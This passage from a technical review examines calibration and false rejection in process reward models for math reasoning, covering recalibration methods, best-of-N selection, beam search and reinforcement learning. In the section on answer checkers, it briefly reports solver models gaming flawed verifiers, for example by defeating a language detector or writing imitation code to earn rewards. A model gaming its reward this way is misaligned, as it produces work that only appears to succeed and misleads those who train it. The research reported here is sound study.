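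The study by Park and colleagues also contains a real case of good ranking with poor calibration. ReasonEval-7B was fairly well calibrated from the start, unlike the Qwen scorer. But when each was used to pick one of 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B to each MATH500 problem, the Qwen scorer's pick was right 86.4% of the time and ReasonEval-7B's 62.8%. A random pick would have been right 75.6% of the time.

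### Better calibration, then overshoot

If a scorer starts out too lenient, extra negatives can improve its calibration before they damage it. Suppose its log-odds are too high by 1, and each round of harvesting lowers them by 1. A step with a true 0.80 probability of being correct then gets these scores:

| Rounds of harvesting | Score | True probability minus score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | −0.12 |
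| 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.35 | +0.45 |

The scorer is calibrated after one round, but a second round leaves it with a larger error than it had at the start, in the opposite direction. The numbers are invented, and the argument applies only to scorers that are too lenient about correctness itself.

Qiao and colleagues measured a similar tradeoff without adding negatives. Their method, BayesianPRM, combines several scores for each step, giving more weight to the reliable ones and to the lower ones. Across four benchmarks, the average Brier score improved from 0.209 with a standard scorer to 0.173. The part from overestimates fell from 0.195 to 0.148, while the part from underestimates rose from 0.0145 to 0.0255, with increases on all four benchmarks. The overall score still improved because the standard scorer's scores had been far too high.

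No study appears to have drawn a reliability curve for individual steps before and after training on harvested negatives. Agrawal and colleagues report neither ECE nor a Brier score for PRISM, and Juneja and colleagues report solver accuracies and classification rates, which don't measure calibration. Shihab and Afrin come closest. They found a worse Brier score after retraining, but for whole solutions.

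If PRMBench's threshold was 0.5, PRISM's error rates imply that the retrained Qwen scorer was miscalibrated and rejected too many valid steps. When a calibrated scorer rejects steps at that threshold, fewer than half of them must be valid. By the earlier count, valid steps made up 48% of the Qwen scorer's rejections before PRISM, just under that limit, and 60% afterwards. The steps rejected by the retrained scorer therefore scored at least 10 percentage points too low on average, since their scores were below 0.5 but 60% of them were valid.

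A direct measurement would need thousands of labelled steps. In a bin of ten steps that are each correct with probability 0.9, the observed frequency differs from 0.9 by 7 percentage points on average through chance alone. With 100 steps in the bin, the average difference is still more than 2 points.

### Pairwise losses and the missing level

PRISM's pairwise loss depends only on the gap between two scores and doesn't constrain their level, so there was no particular reason to expect calibrated scores. Researchers can still report an ECE for a model trained this way, but they usually compute it on preference probabilities, a common practice that *RewardUQ* (2026) describes. For example, if two steps have log-odds of 0 and −2, a pairwise model working with log-odds gives the higher-scoring step an 88% chance of being preferred. That probability could be perfectly calibrated even if both step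 scores, 0.50 and 0.12, were far too low.

Agnihotri and Kapoor converted the raw outputs of a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs into probabilities that a sampled answer was correct. The model predicted 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.455. Fitting two parameters on 100 labelled answers reduced the ECE to 0.073.

### Repairs after training

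The easiest repair is to choose a new threshold using a labelled sample. In the ten-step example, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 accepts all eight valid steps but also one of the two wrong ones. This doesn't change the scores, so any product or reward computed from them is still too low.

Temperature scaling divides each step's log-odds z by a number T:

$$r=\sigma(z/T)$$

A temperature T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, which helps when a scorer's outputs are too extreme in both directions. But no score can cross 0.5, so temperature scaling doesn't change any verdict at that threshold and can't undo a base-rate shift.

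Platt scaling adds a shift:

$$r=\sigma(az+b)$$

The developer chooses a and b to make the labels in the sample as likely as possible. For the overconfident scorer from the discussion of base rates, adding 2.2 to the step's log-odds of −2.70 wasn't enough, but halving the log-odds before adding 2.2 (a = 0.5, b = 2.2) gives the correct score of 0.70.

Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a piecewise-constant function that never decreases as the score rises. If the steps in a higher-scoring group are correct less often than those in the group below, it merges the groups and assigns both the combined frequency of correct steps. In the ten-step example, it would turn scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 1.00, 0.75 and 0. Ten labels are too few to justify a score of 1.00, and isotonic regression generally needs more data than Platt scaling because it can fit noise more easily.

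All these methods, like estimating the base rate, need labels on a random sample of the intended solver's output, not on the harvested set.

Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned a small part of the scorer on solutions to 500 MATH training problems. They replaced its single output with estimates of the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. For a quantile β, a true success rate p and an estimate r, the loss is

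$$\beta\max(0,\,p-r)+(1-\beta)\max(0,\,r-p)$$

At β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the 10% estimate is deliberately low. The improved Brier scores in the earlier table use the median. For Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, giving every step a score of zero would produce a Brier score of about 0.004 at most, so the reported 0.003 is weak evidence that the scorer can pick out promising steps.

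The low estimate is useful for deciding how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success takes about log(0.01)/log(1 − p) attempts. Using this rule with the original Qwen scores, Llama-3.2-1B sampled about one solution per MATH500 problem and reached 22.8% accuracy. With the 10% estimates, it sampled 64% of the maximum of 64 solutions and reached 46.2%, close to the 47.6% it reached with all 64.

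The same estimate would over-reject by design if it were used to filter steps. Quantile regression also needs fractional targets such as success rates. With human labels of 0 or 1, the median is 1 whenever a step is more likely right than wrong, so the method would output 0 or 1 instead of a probability.

### What 100 labels can do

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested Platt scaling on step correctness. Their scorer is a general "decision model" with 26 billion parameters that assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. They asked it whether each step in ProcessBench was correct, and compared it with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and with an ordinary language model of similar size. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a correct step scores higher than a wrong one.

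| Scorer | Labels | Ranking | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | 0 | 0.972 | 0.051 | 0.073 |
| Decision model | 100 | 0.972 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 100 | 0.954 | 0.051 | 0.012 |
| Ordinary language model | 0 | 0.940 | 0.122 | 0.211 |
| Ordinary language model | 100 | 0.940 | 0.058 | 0.015 |

Each label covers a whole solution, and solutions average about five steps, so 100 labels cover roughly 500 steps. That is still a small amount of labelling for a sevenfold drop in the decision model's ECE.

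After fitting, the three scorers have almost the same ECE, but they still differ in Brier score and in how well they rank steps. The decision model had a lower Brier score than the Qwen scorer in all 20 random splits of the data, but it is nearly four times as large, so the result doesn't show that its design is better. The paper doesn't report the Qwen scorer's ECE before fitting, so it is unclear how far its raw scores were from the actual frequency of correct steps.

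Better calibration barely changed the decision model's ability to find errors. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 0.770 without labels and 0.772 with 100.

### Limits of recalibration

Platt scaling left every ranking figure in that table unchanged because, like any increasing function, it preserves the order of the scores. If a valid step scores 0.3 and a wrong one 0.4, no such function can rank the valid step higher.

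The overlap example, where the ranking is reversed, is the extreme case. Isotonic regression would merge the two groups and give every step 0.90. The scorer would then have an ECE of zero but could not tell the groups apart. Repairing the scorer requires information beyond the score, either from retraining with matched valid steps or from fitting each kind of step separately.

A fit can also fail when the solver or the problems change. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their decision model's scores for whole answers on MATH solutions from four language models, then used the scores as rewards to train a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B. The fit held up reasonably well, with an ECE of 0.074 and scores that were slightly too low. When they repeated the training on problems that Qwen3-1.7B usually failed, the average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

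At a threshold of 0.5, the same scorer accepted 65% of the correct answers to those hard problems, even though its scores were too high on average. Lowering the scores to match the true success rate would improve average calibration but cause the scorer to reject even more correct answers.

Calibration fitted on mathematics also transferred poorly to other subjects. On programming problems, it reduced the decision model's ECE only from 0.162 to 0.142, while a new fit on 100 programming answers reduced it to 0.090. For the ordinary language model, the mathematics fit increased ECE in all four other subjects, including from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction-following tasks.

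Park and colleagues found that temperature scaling and isotonic regression often calibrated poorly on AIME. Both methods use only the score, so they give a step scored 0.9 the same correction on an easy problem as on a hard one. Fine-tuning did better, probably because the scorer could also use the question and the position of the step. A developer who relies on a score-only method needs new labels whenever the solver or the type of problem changes, and after every round of harvesting, since each round can shift the scores.

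## What false rejection costs in selection, search and reinforcement learning

How the developer uses the scores determines whether new labels are worth paying for after every round of harvesting. A low score on a valid step does almost no harm in some systems but ends the attempt in others.

### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a solution passes only if the scorer accepts every step. If the scorer rejects valid steps independently at a rate β, a correct ten-step solution passes with probability (1 − β)¹⁰. The original Qwen scorer's rate on PRMBench is 4.27%, which gives a 65% chance of passing. PRISM's rate is 12.69%, which gives 26%.

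The real fall in the pass rate is smaller because rejections cluster. A scorer that wrongly rejects a step because of its method or notation tends to reject several steps of the same solution, but one rejection is enough to fail it. Suppose the 12.69% average comes from rejecting 3% of valid steps in four-fifths of solutions and 51% in the rest. Then 59% of correct solutions pass, nearly all of them from the first group, where the pass rate is 74%, compared with less than 0.1% in the second.

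### When an equal shift changes the winner

Best-of-N selection often has no threshold, but an equal drop in all scores can still matter, depending on how the developer combines the step scores. If half the training steps are negatives but 90% of steps in use are correct, training divides the predicted odds that each step is correct by nine. This can change which solution wins when the developer multiplies the step scores.

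| Solution | Step score before | Product before | Step score after | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.086 |
| Two steps | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.095 |

The longer solution has better steps and a better overall chance of being right, but it scores lower than the two-step solution after the shift. A solution with steps at 0.97 could run to 14 steps before the shift and still outscore the two-step one, but it can run to only 9 afterwards. A scorer that has become too strict in this way therefore favours solutions that skip steps.

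The minimum and last-step rules keep the original order of solutions, because each uses a single step's score. Averaging can change it. A solution with steps at 0.99 and 0.60 has a slightly lower average than one with two steps at 0.80, but after the same shift of 2.2 down in log-odds, the first averages 0.53 and the second 0.31. Adding 2.2 to every step's log-odds before combining the scores corrects all of these cases.

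### The case for precision first

Agrawal and colleagues argue that developers should worry much more about false acceptance than false rejection. When a scorer rejects a correct step, the system has to explore further, but when it accepts a wrong one, the search builds on the mistake or reinforcement learning teaches the solver to repeat it. They support their argument with a theorem about best-of-N selection.

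The theorem treats the scorer as a judge that accepts or rejects whole solutions. Let p be the share of sampled solutions that are correct, α the false acceptance rate and β the false rejection rate. The share of solutions that the scorer accepts is

$$q=p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha$$

The system samples N solutions and picks one of the accepted ones at random. If the scorer accepts none, the system picks any of the N. The chance that its pick is correct is

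$$P_N=(1-m)\,\frac{p(1-\beta)}{q}+m\,\frac{p\beta}{1-q},\qquad m=(1-q)^N$$

where m is the chance that the scorer accepts none of the N solutions. The first term covers the case in which it accepts something, and the second covers the case in which it accepts nothing. As N grows, the second term vanishes and accuracy approaches p(1 − β)/q, the precision of the accepted solutions.

If the scorer never rejects a correct solution, this limit is p/(p + (1 − p)α), which is below 1 whenever α is above zero. If the scorer never accepts a wrong solution, the limit is 1 for any β below 1. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false acceptance caps accuracy no matter how many samples are drawn, while false rejection only increases the number of samples needed.

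Both halves of the theorem are correct, but each sets the other error to zero. Real scorers make both, and then the odds that the pick is correct approach

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

so false rejection lowers the ceiling too. With 20% of samples correct and a 20% false acceptance rate, raising false rejection from 5% to 40% lowers the ceiling from 54% to 43%. Accepting half as many correct solutions does as much damage to the ceiling as accepting twice as many wrong ones.

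With only two samples, the formula simplifies to

$$P_2=p+p(1-p)(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Here a one-point increase in the false rejection rate does exactly as much harm as a one-point increase in the false acceptance rate. A precise scorer's advantage therefore depends on having many samples.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives a closely related formula for systems that give no answer when the scorer accepts nothing. The analysis shows that false acceptances hardly matter while N times their average rate is small. With a small budget, success depends mainly on how many correct solutions the system finds and the scorer accepts.

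### Testing the theorem with two scorers

The table shows the calculated percentage of problems on which the system picks a correct solution with a lenient scorer (20% false acceptance, 5% false rejection) and a strict one (10% false acceptance, 40% false rejection). Again, 20% of samples are correct. The last column is for a second strict scorer, which has the same average error rates as the first but rejects every correct solution on a third of the problems and 10% of correct solutions on the others.

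| Samples | Lenient | Strict, errors spread evenly | Strict, errors concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 28 | 28 |
| 4 | 45 | 40 | 38 |
| 8 | 53 | 52 | 46 |
| 16 | 54 | 59 | 48 |
| Very many | 54 | 60 | 46 |

When errors are spread evenly, the lenient scorer does better with up to eight samples. The strict one does better with nine or more, which fits the precision-first argument. A developer who can draw only four samples should choose the lenient scorer, even though its maximum performance is lower.

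The last column violates the theorem's assumption that the scorer rejects each correct solution independently. If only one method works on a problem and the scorer always rejects it, extra samples don't help, and they can do harm by supplying more wrong solutions for the scorer to accept. On the affected third of problems, a random pick would be right 20% of the time, while the strict scorer's pick is right 6% of the time with 16 samples and almost never with very many. Overall, the strict scorer does worse than the lenient one at every budget of two or more samples in the table.

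False acceptances cluster too, so a fair comparison can't assume that only the strict scorer makes clustered errors. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Solvers also fail repeatedly on particular problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time, so ten attempts would solve 96% of problems if all were equally hard. Its solve rates on individual problems imply only 61%. Correct solutions to the hard problems are scarce, so rejecting one does more harm than rejecting one of dozens on an easy problem.

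Many systems submit the highest-scoring solution instead of choosing among all those above a threshold. Iyengar shows that, with many samples, the accuracy of these systems approaches the scorer's precision at the very top of its score range. A false rejection does not affect accuracy as long as another correct solution scores highest. On a problem with plenty of conventional solutions, the scorer could give every unconventional one a score near zero without changing the answer.

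### Why pruning makes a false rejection final

In best-of-N selection, a new sample can replace a valid solution that scored too low. In step-by-step search, the scorer decides which partial solutions get to continue. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, study a common version called step-level beam search:

1. The solver writes K candidates for the next step.
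2. The scorer ranks the resulting partial solutions.
3. The search keeps the best b and drops the others.
4. The solver writes K/b continuations for each survivor, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete.

The search never returns to a partial solution it has dropped. Once it has dropped every valid one, it can succeed only if the solver later corrects a mistake or reaches the right answer by luck.

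A search can recover from a false rejection if another valid candidate remains. If every step has four valid candidates, the search drops any that score below a threshold, and errors are independent, then at PRISM's 12.69% false-rejection rate the search would lose all four at some point in ten steps only 0.3% of the time. But four candidates often express the same idea in different words. If the scorer accepts or rejects them together, that figure rises to 74%.

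Yu and colleagues compared PRM-guided beam search with repeated sampling, in which the solver writes complete solutions unguided. They used two 7-billion-parameter solvers and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct. With a single solution, beam search led by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K. It was behind at 16 solutions, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH.

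In this comparison, search had the advantage of far more computation per finished solution, because the solver wrote eight candidates at each step for every path the search kept. Coverage, however, favours repeated sampling, because more varied solutions tend to raise it and nobody has to find the correct one among the 32.

The researchers also examined failed searches guided by an outcome value model, which estimates a partial solution's chance of leading to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of these failures, depending on the solver and benchmark, the search at some step discarded every valid partial solution it had. A partial solution counted as valid if at least one of several continuations from it reached the right answer, so some of those counted as valid probably contained mistakes that a continuation corrected.

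The paper predicts similar results for PRMs but doesn't repeat the analysis for them. It also can't separate the two scoring errors, because a valid path drops out when its own score is too low or when enough wrong paths score too high. The scorers were not trained on harvested negatives, so the study shows how much misranking harms search but gives only indirect evidence of how much harm over-rejection from training on such negatives would do.

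*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) constructs an extreme case, a solver and a problem for which a search that keeps one path discards the best solution at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. The search prunes by the probability the solver assigns to each path, so the example applies to PRMs only by analogy.

Widening the search to protect valid steps from rejection also increases the risk of false acceptances, because each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong step to get a high score by accident. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) derives a point beyond which extra candidates make beam search worse, depending on how noisy the scorer is.

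### PRISM in selection and search

Agrawal and colleagues found that PRISM improved beam search, even though its extra rejections should hurt most there. They tested guided beam search and best-of-N selection on 100 MATH-500 problems, on problems from AIME 2024 and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. PRISM beat the original Qwen scorer in every setting they report. They report maximum gains of 22% for guided search and 33% for best-of-N, but don't say whether these are percentage points or relative improvements.

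The results are good evidence that PRISM's lost recall did not outweigh its benefits on these tasks. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because the experiments used a different selection rule. Both methods grouped the finished solutions by final answer, added up the scores in each group and chose the answer with the highest total.

Under this rule, a correct solution with a low score still adds something to its answer's total. Lowering every score can even help the right answer win. Suppose three solutions reach the right answer and score 0.9 each, while five reach the same wrong answer and score 0.7 each. The wrong answer wins by 3.5 to 2.7. Dividing the odds of every score by nine lowers the scores to 0.50 and 0.21, and the right answer then wins by 1.5 to 1.0.

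The scorer in this example has not become better at distinguishing correct from incorrect reasoning. When all the scores are high, the weighted vote is close to a plain majority vote, and lowering them gives differences in quality more influence. Some of PRISM's gain could come from this effect alone. Agrawal and colleagues could check this by subtracting a constant from the original scorer's log-odds until its false rejection rate matches PRISM's, then repeating the experiments.

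### What happens when the solver learns from the scores

In reinforcement learning, the scores change what the solver writes in future. A common training goal rewards high scores but penalises the solver for moving away from its starting behaviour. Agrawal and colleagues give the standard solution for the probability of writing a step y:

$$\pi^{*}(y)=\frac{\pi_{0}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

Here π₀ is the starting probability, r is the score, λ is the penalty strength, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. They use the formula to show how strongly training can favour an overrated wrong step.

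The formula also applies to a valid step that is scored too low. Suppose the solver is initially equally likely to use either of two valid methods, and the scorer gives one 0.9 and the other 0.5. With λ at 0.1, the probability of the second method falls from 50% to 2%. Sampling more solutions after training won't restore its old frequency, because the solver has learned to avoid it. False rejection in training can therefore cause a lasting loss that the best-of-N theorem doesn't cover.

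Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the solver writes several solutions to the same problem. Training makes a solution more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Subtracting the same amount from every reward in a group therefore has no effect, but if every reward is zero, the solver learns nothing from that problem.

This makes false rejection harmful on hard problems. If the solver is right 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight contain a correct solution. If the reward rejects half of the correct solutions, only 34% of groups contain one that earns a reward.

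### Errors in answer checkers

The main experiments on false rejection in reinforcement learning concern verifiers that check final answers or code. They give evidence on how solvers respond to bad rewards, but they don't test step scorers.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added consistent errors to a verifier for decimal arithmetic, then trained two language models and tracked their true accuracy. The title refers to the possible outcomes: a model may reach its expected accuracy late, level off below it, or lose accuracy.

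False rejections mostly delayed learning. One verifier rejected correct answers whenever the solution used a common formatting marker for equations. The solvers learned to avoid the marker and eventually reached about the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier. A stricter verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector fail. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

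False acceptances did more damage than false rejections. When the verifier accepted any output containing "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving too early. When it accepted any output containing "python", the solver learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. These results support Agrawal and colleagues' view that false acceptance is the more dangerous error.

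However, the solvers could escape the false rejections by changing the format or language while doing the same arithmetic. If a scorer instead rejects the mathematical method, the solver has to find another, and on some problems there may be no other it can manage. Egashira and colleagues similarly note that if a verifier rejects every answer in some domain, training there can at best plateau, because the solver never receives a useful reward.

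Random errors seem easier to tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems while reversing some of the test results. With errors in up to 20% of groups, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached with clean rewards. At 30%, it was 2 points lower. The estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

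These figures describe an unusually mild kind of error. Each error reversed the results for every solution in a group, and the researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up. A PRM's blind spot would affect only some solutions in a group and would persist when the problem came up again. When Plesner and colleagues reversed results for individual solutions at a 10% rate, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% for whole-group errors at the same rate and 90.0% with clean rewards. This result comes from only two runs, but it suggests that the 20% figure is too optimistic for a PRM.

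Plesner and colleagues tried to vary the two error rates separately, but they explain that their design can't distinguish their effects. A false-rejection event marks every correct solution in a group wrong, and a false-acceptance event marks every incorrect solution right. Ignoring penalties for bad formatting, either event alone gives all the solutions the same reward, so the solver learns nothing from the group. If both happen, the rewards are reversed. With 40% false rejection and 5% false acceptance, 57% of groups keep the correct signal, 2% get a reversed one and 41% get none. Swapping the two rates gives the same percentages.

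*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured false rejections by a widely used program that compares mathematical answers. The program marked 226,000 responses wrong, but two language models agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual check of 200 of those 87,000 found one mistake. The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the false rejection rate.

Early in training, the program accepted no solutions for 50% of problems, while the language models accepted none for 35%. The solver therefore learned nothing from about 15% of problems, even though it had solved each of them at least once. Xu and colleagues chose difficult problems for this experiment, so this share may be smaller for ordinary ones. They then trained a small language model to recover correct answers that the program had rejected. Using it sped up training and raised accuracy by up to 10% on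 their benchmark of answers that are hard to check.

This seems more serious than the delays that Egashira and colleagues found, but the results are compatible. A delay lowers the final score if training stops before the solver catches up. Many of the program's errors also involved answers containing ordinary language. Some questions need such an answer, so a solver can't always avoid these errors by changing its formatting.

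### PRISM as a training reward

Agrawal and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B is more relevant to step scorers because it changes the PRM that supplies the reward. The table gives the results on all six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original scorer (%) | PRISM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.16 | 42.53 |
| AMC | 3.61 | 9.64 |
| MATH-500 | 14.20 | 15.80 |
| AIME | 0.00 | 0.00 |
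| Minerva | 6.25 | 5.88 |
| Olympiad | 5.04 | 4.00 |

The gain on GSM8K is large, but the other differences amount to only a few problems each. The AMC percentages correspond to 3 and 8 correct answers out of 83, and the Minerva percentages correspond to 17 and 16 out of 272.

PRISM's heavier false rejection at Olympiad level could explain why it has no advantage there, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters solves so few Olympiad problems that it may have had little to learn from either PRM. The comparison also omits the model's accuracy before training and its accuracy when trained with a plain answer check as the reward, so it doesn't show how much either PRM helped.

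### How much false rejection each use can bear

In best-of-N selection, when samples take little compute and errors are evenly spread, a system with a false rejection rate of β needs 1/(1 − β) times as many samples to get the same number of accepted correct solutions as it would with no false rejection. On OlympiadBench, the share of correct solutions that passed fell from 85.5% to 72.6% after three rounds of PRISM, so the system would need about 18% more samples. Many developers would accept that increase for a large drop in false acceptance, but a developer who draws two samples per problem should give the two errors equal weight.

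Search tolerates much less false rejection if the solver gets only one attempt at each step. To keep 90% of valid ten-step solutions, the scorer can reject only about 1% of valid steps. Juneja and colleagues allowed up to five attempts per step, which raises the limit to 40% for the same target if every attempt is valid and the scorer's errors are independent. If the scorer rejects all five attempts whenever it rejects the first, the limit remains about 1%. Before relying on retries, a developer should therefore reword some rejected valid steps and check how often the scorer accepts the new wording.

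In reinforcement learning, the average false rejection rate is a poor guide to how much harm a scorer will do. Egashira and colleagues' solvers recovered from a verifier that initially rejected almost every correct answer, because their writing could change. A scorer that rejects only 2% of valid steps could do more lasting harm if those steps all belong to a method that some problems require. Developers can watch for this during training by grouping the solutions with correct final answers by method. If one method keeps producing correct answers but gets low scores and becomes rarer, a mathematician should check those solutions before training continues.
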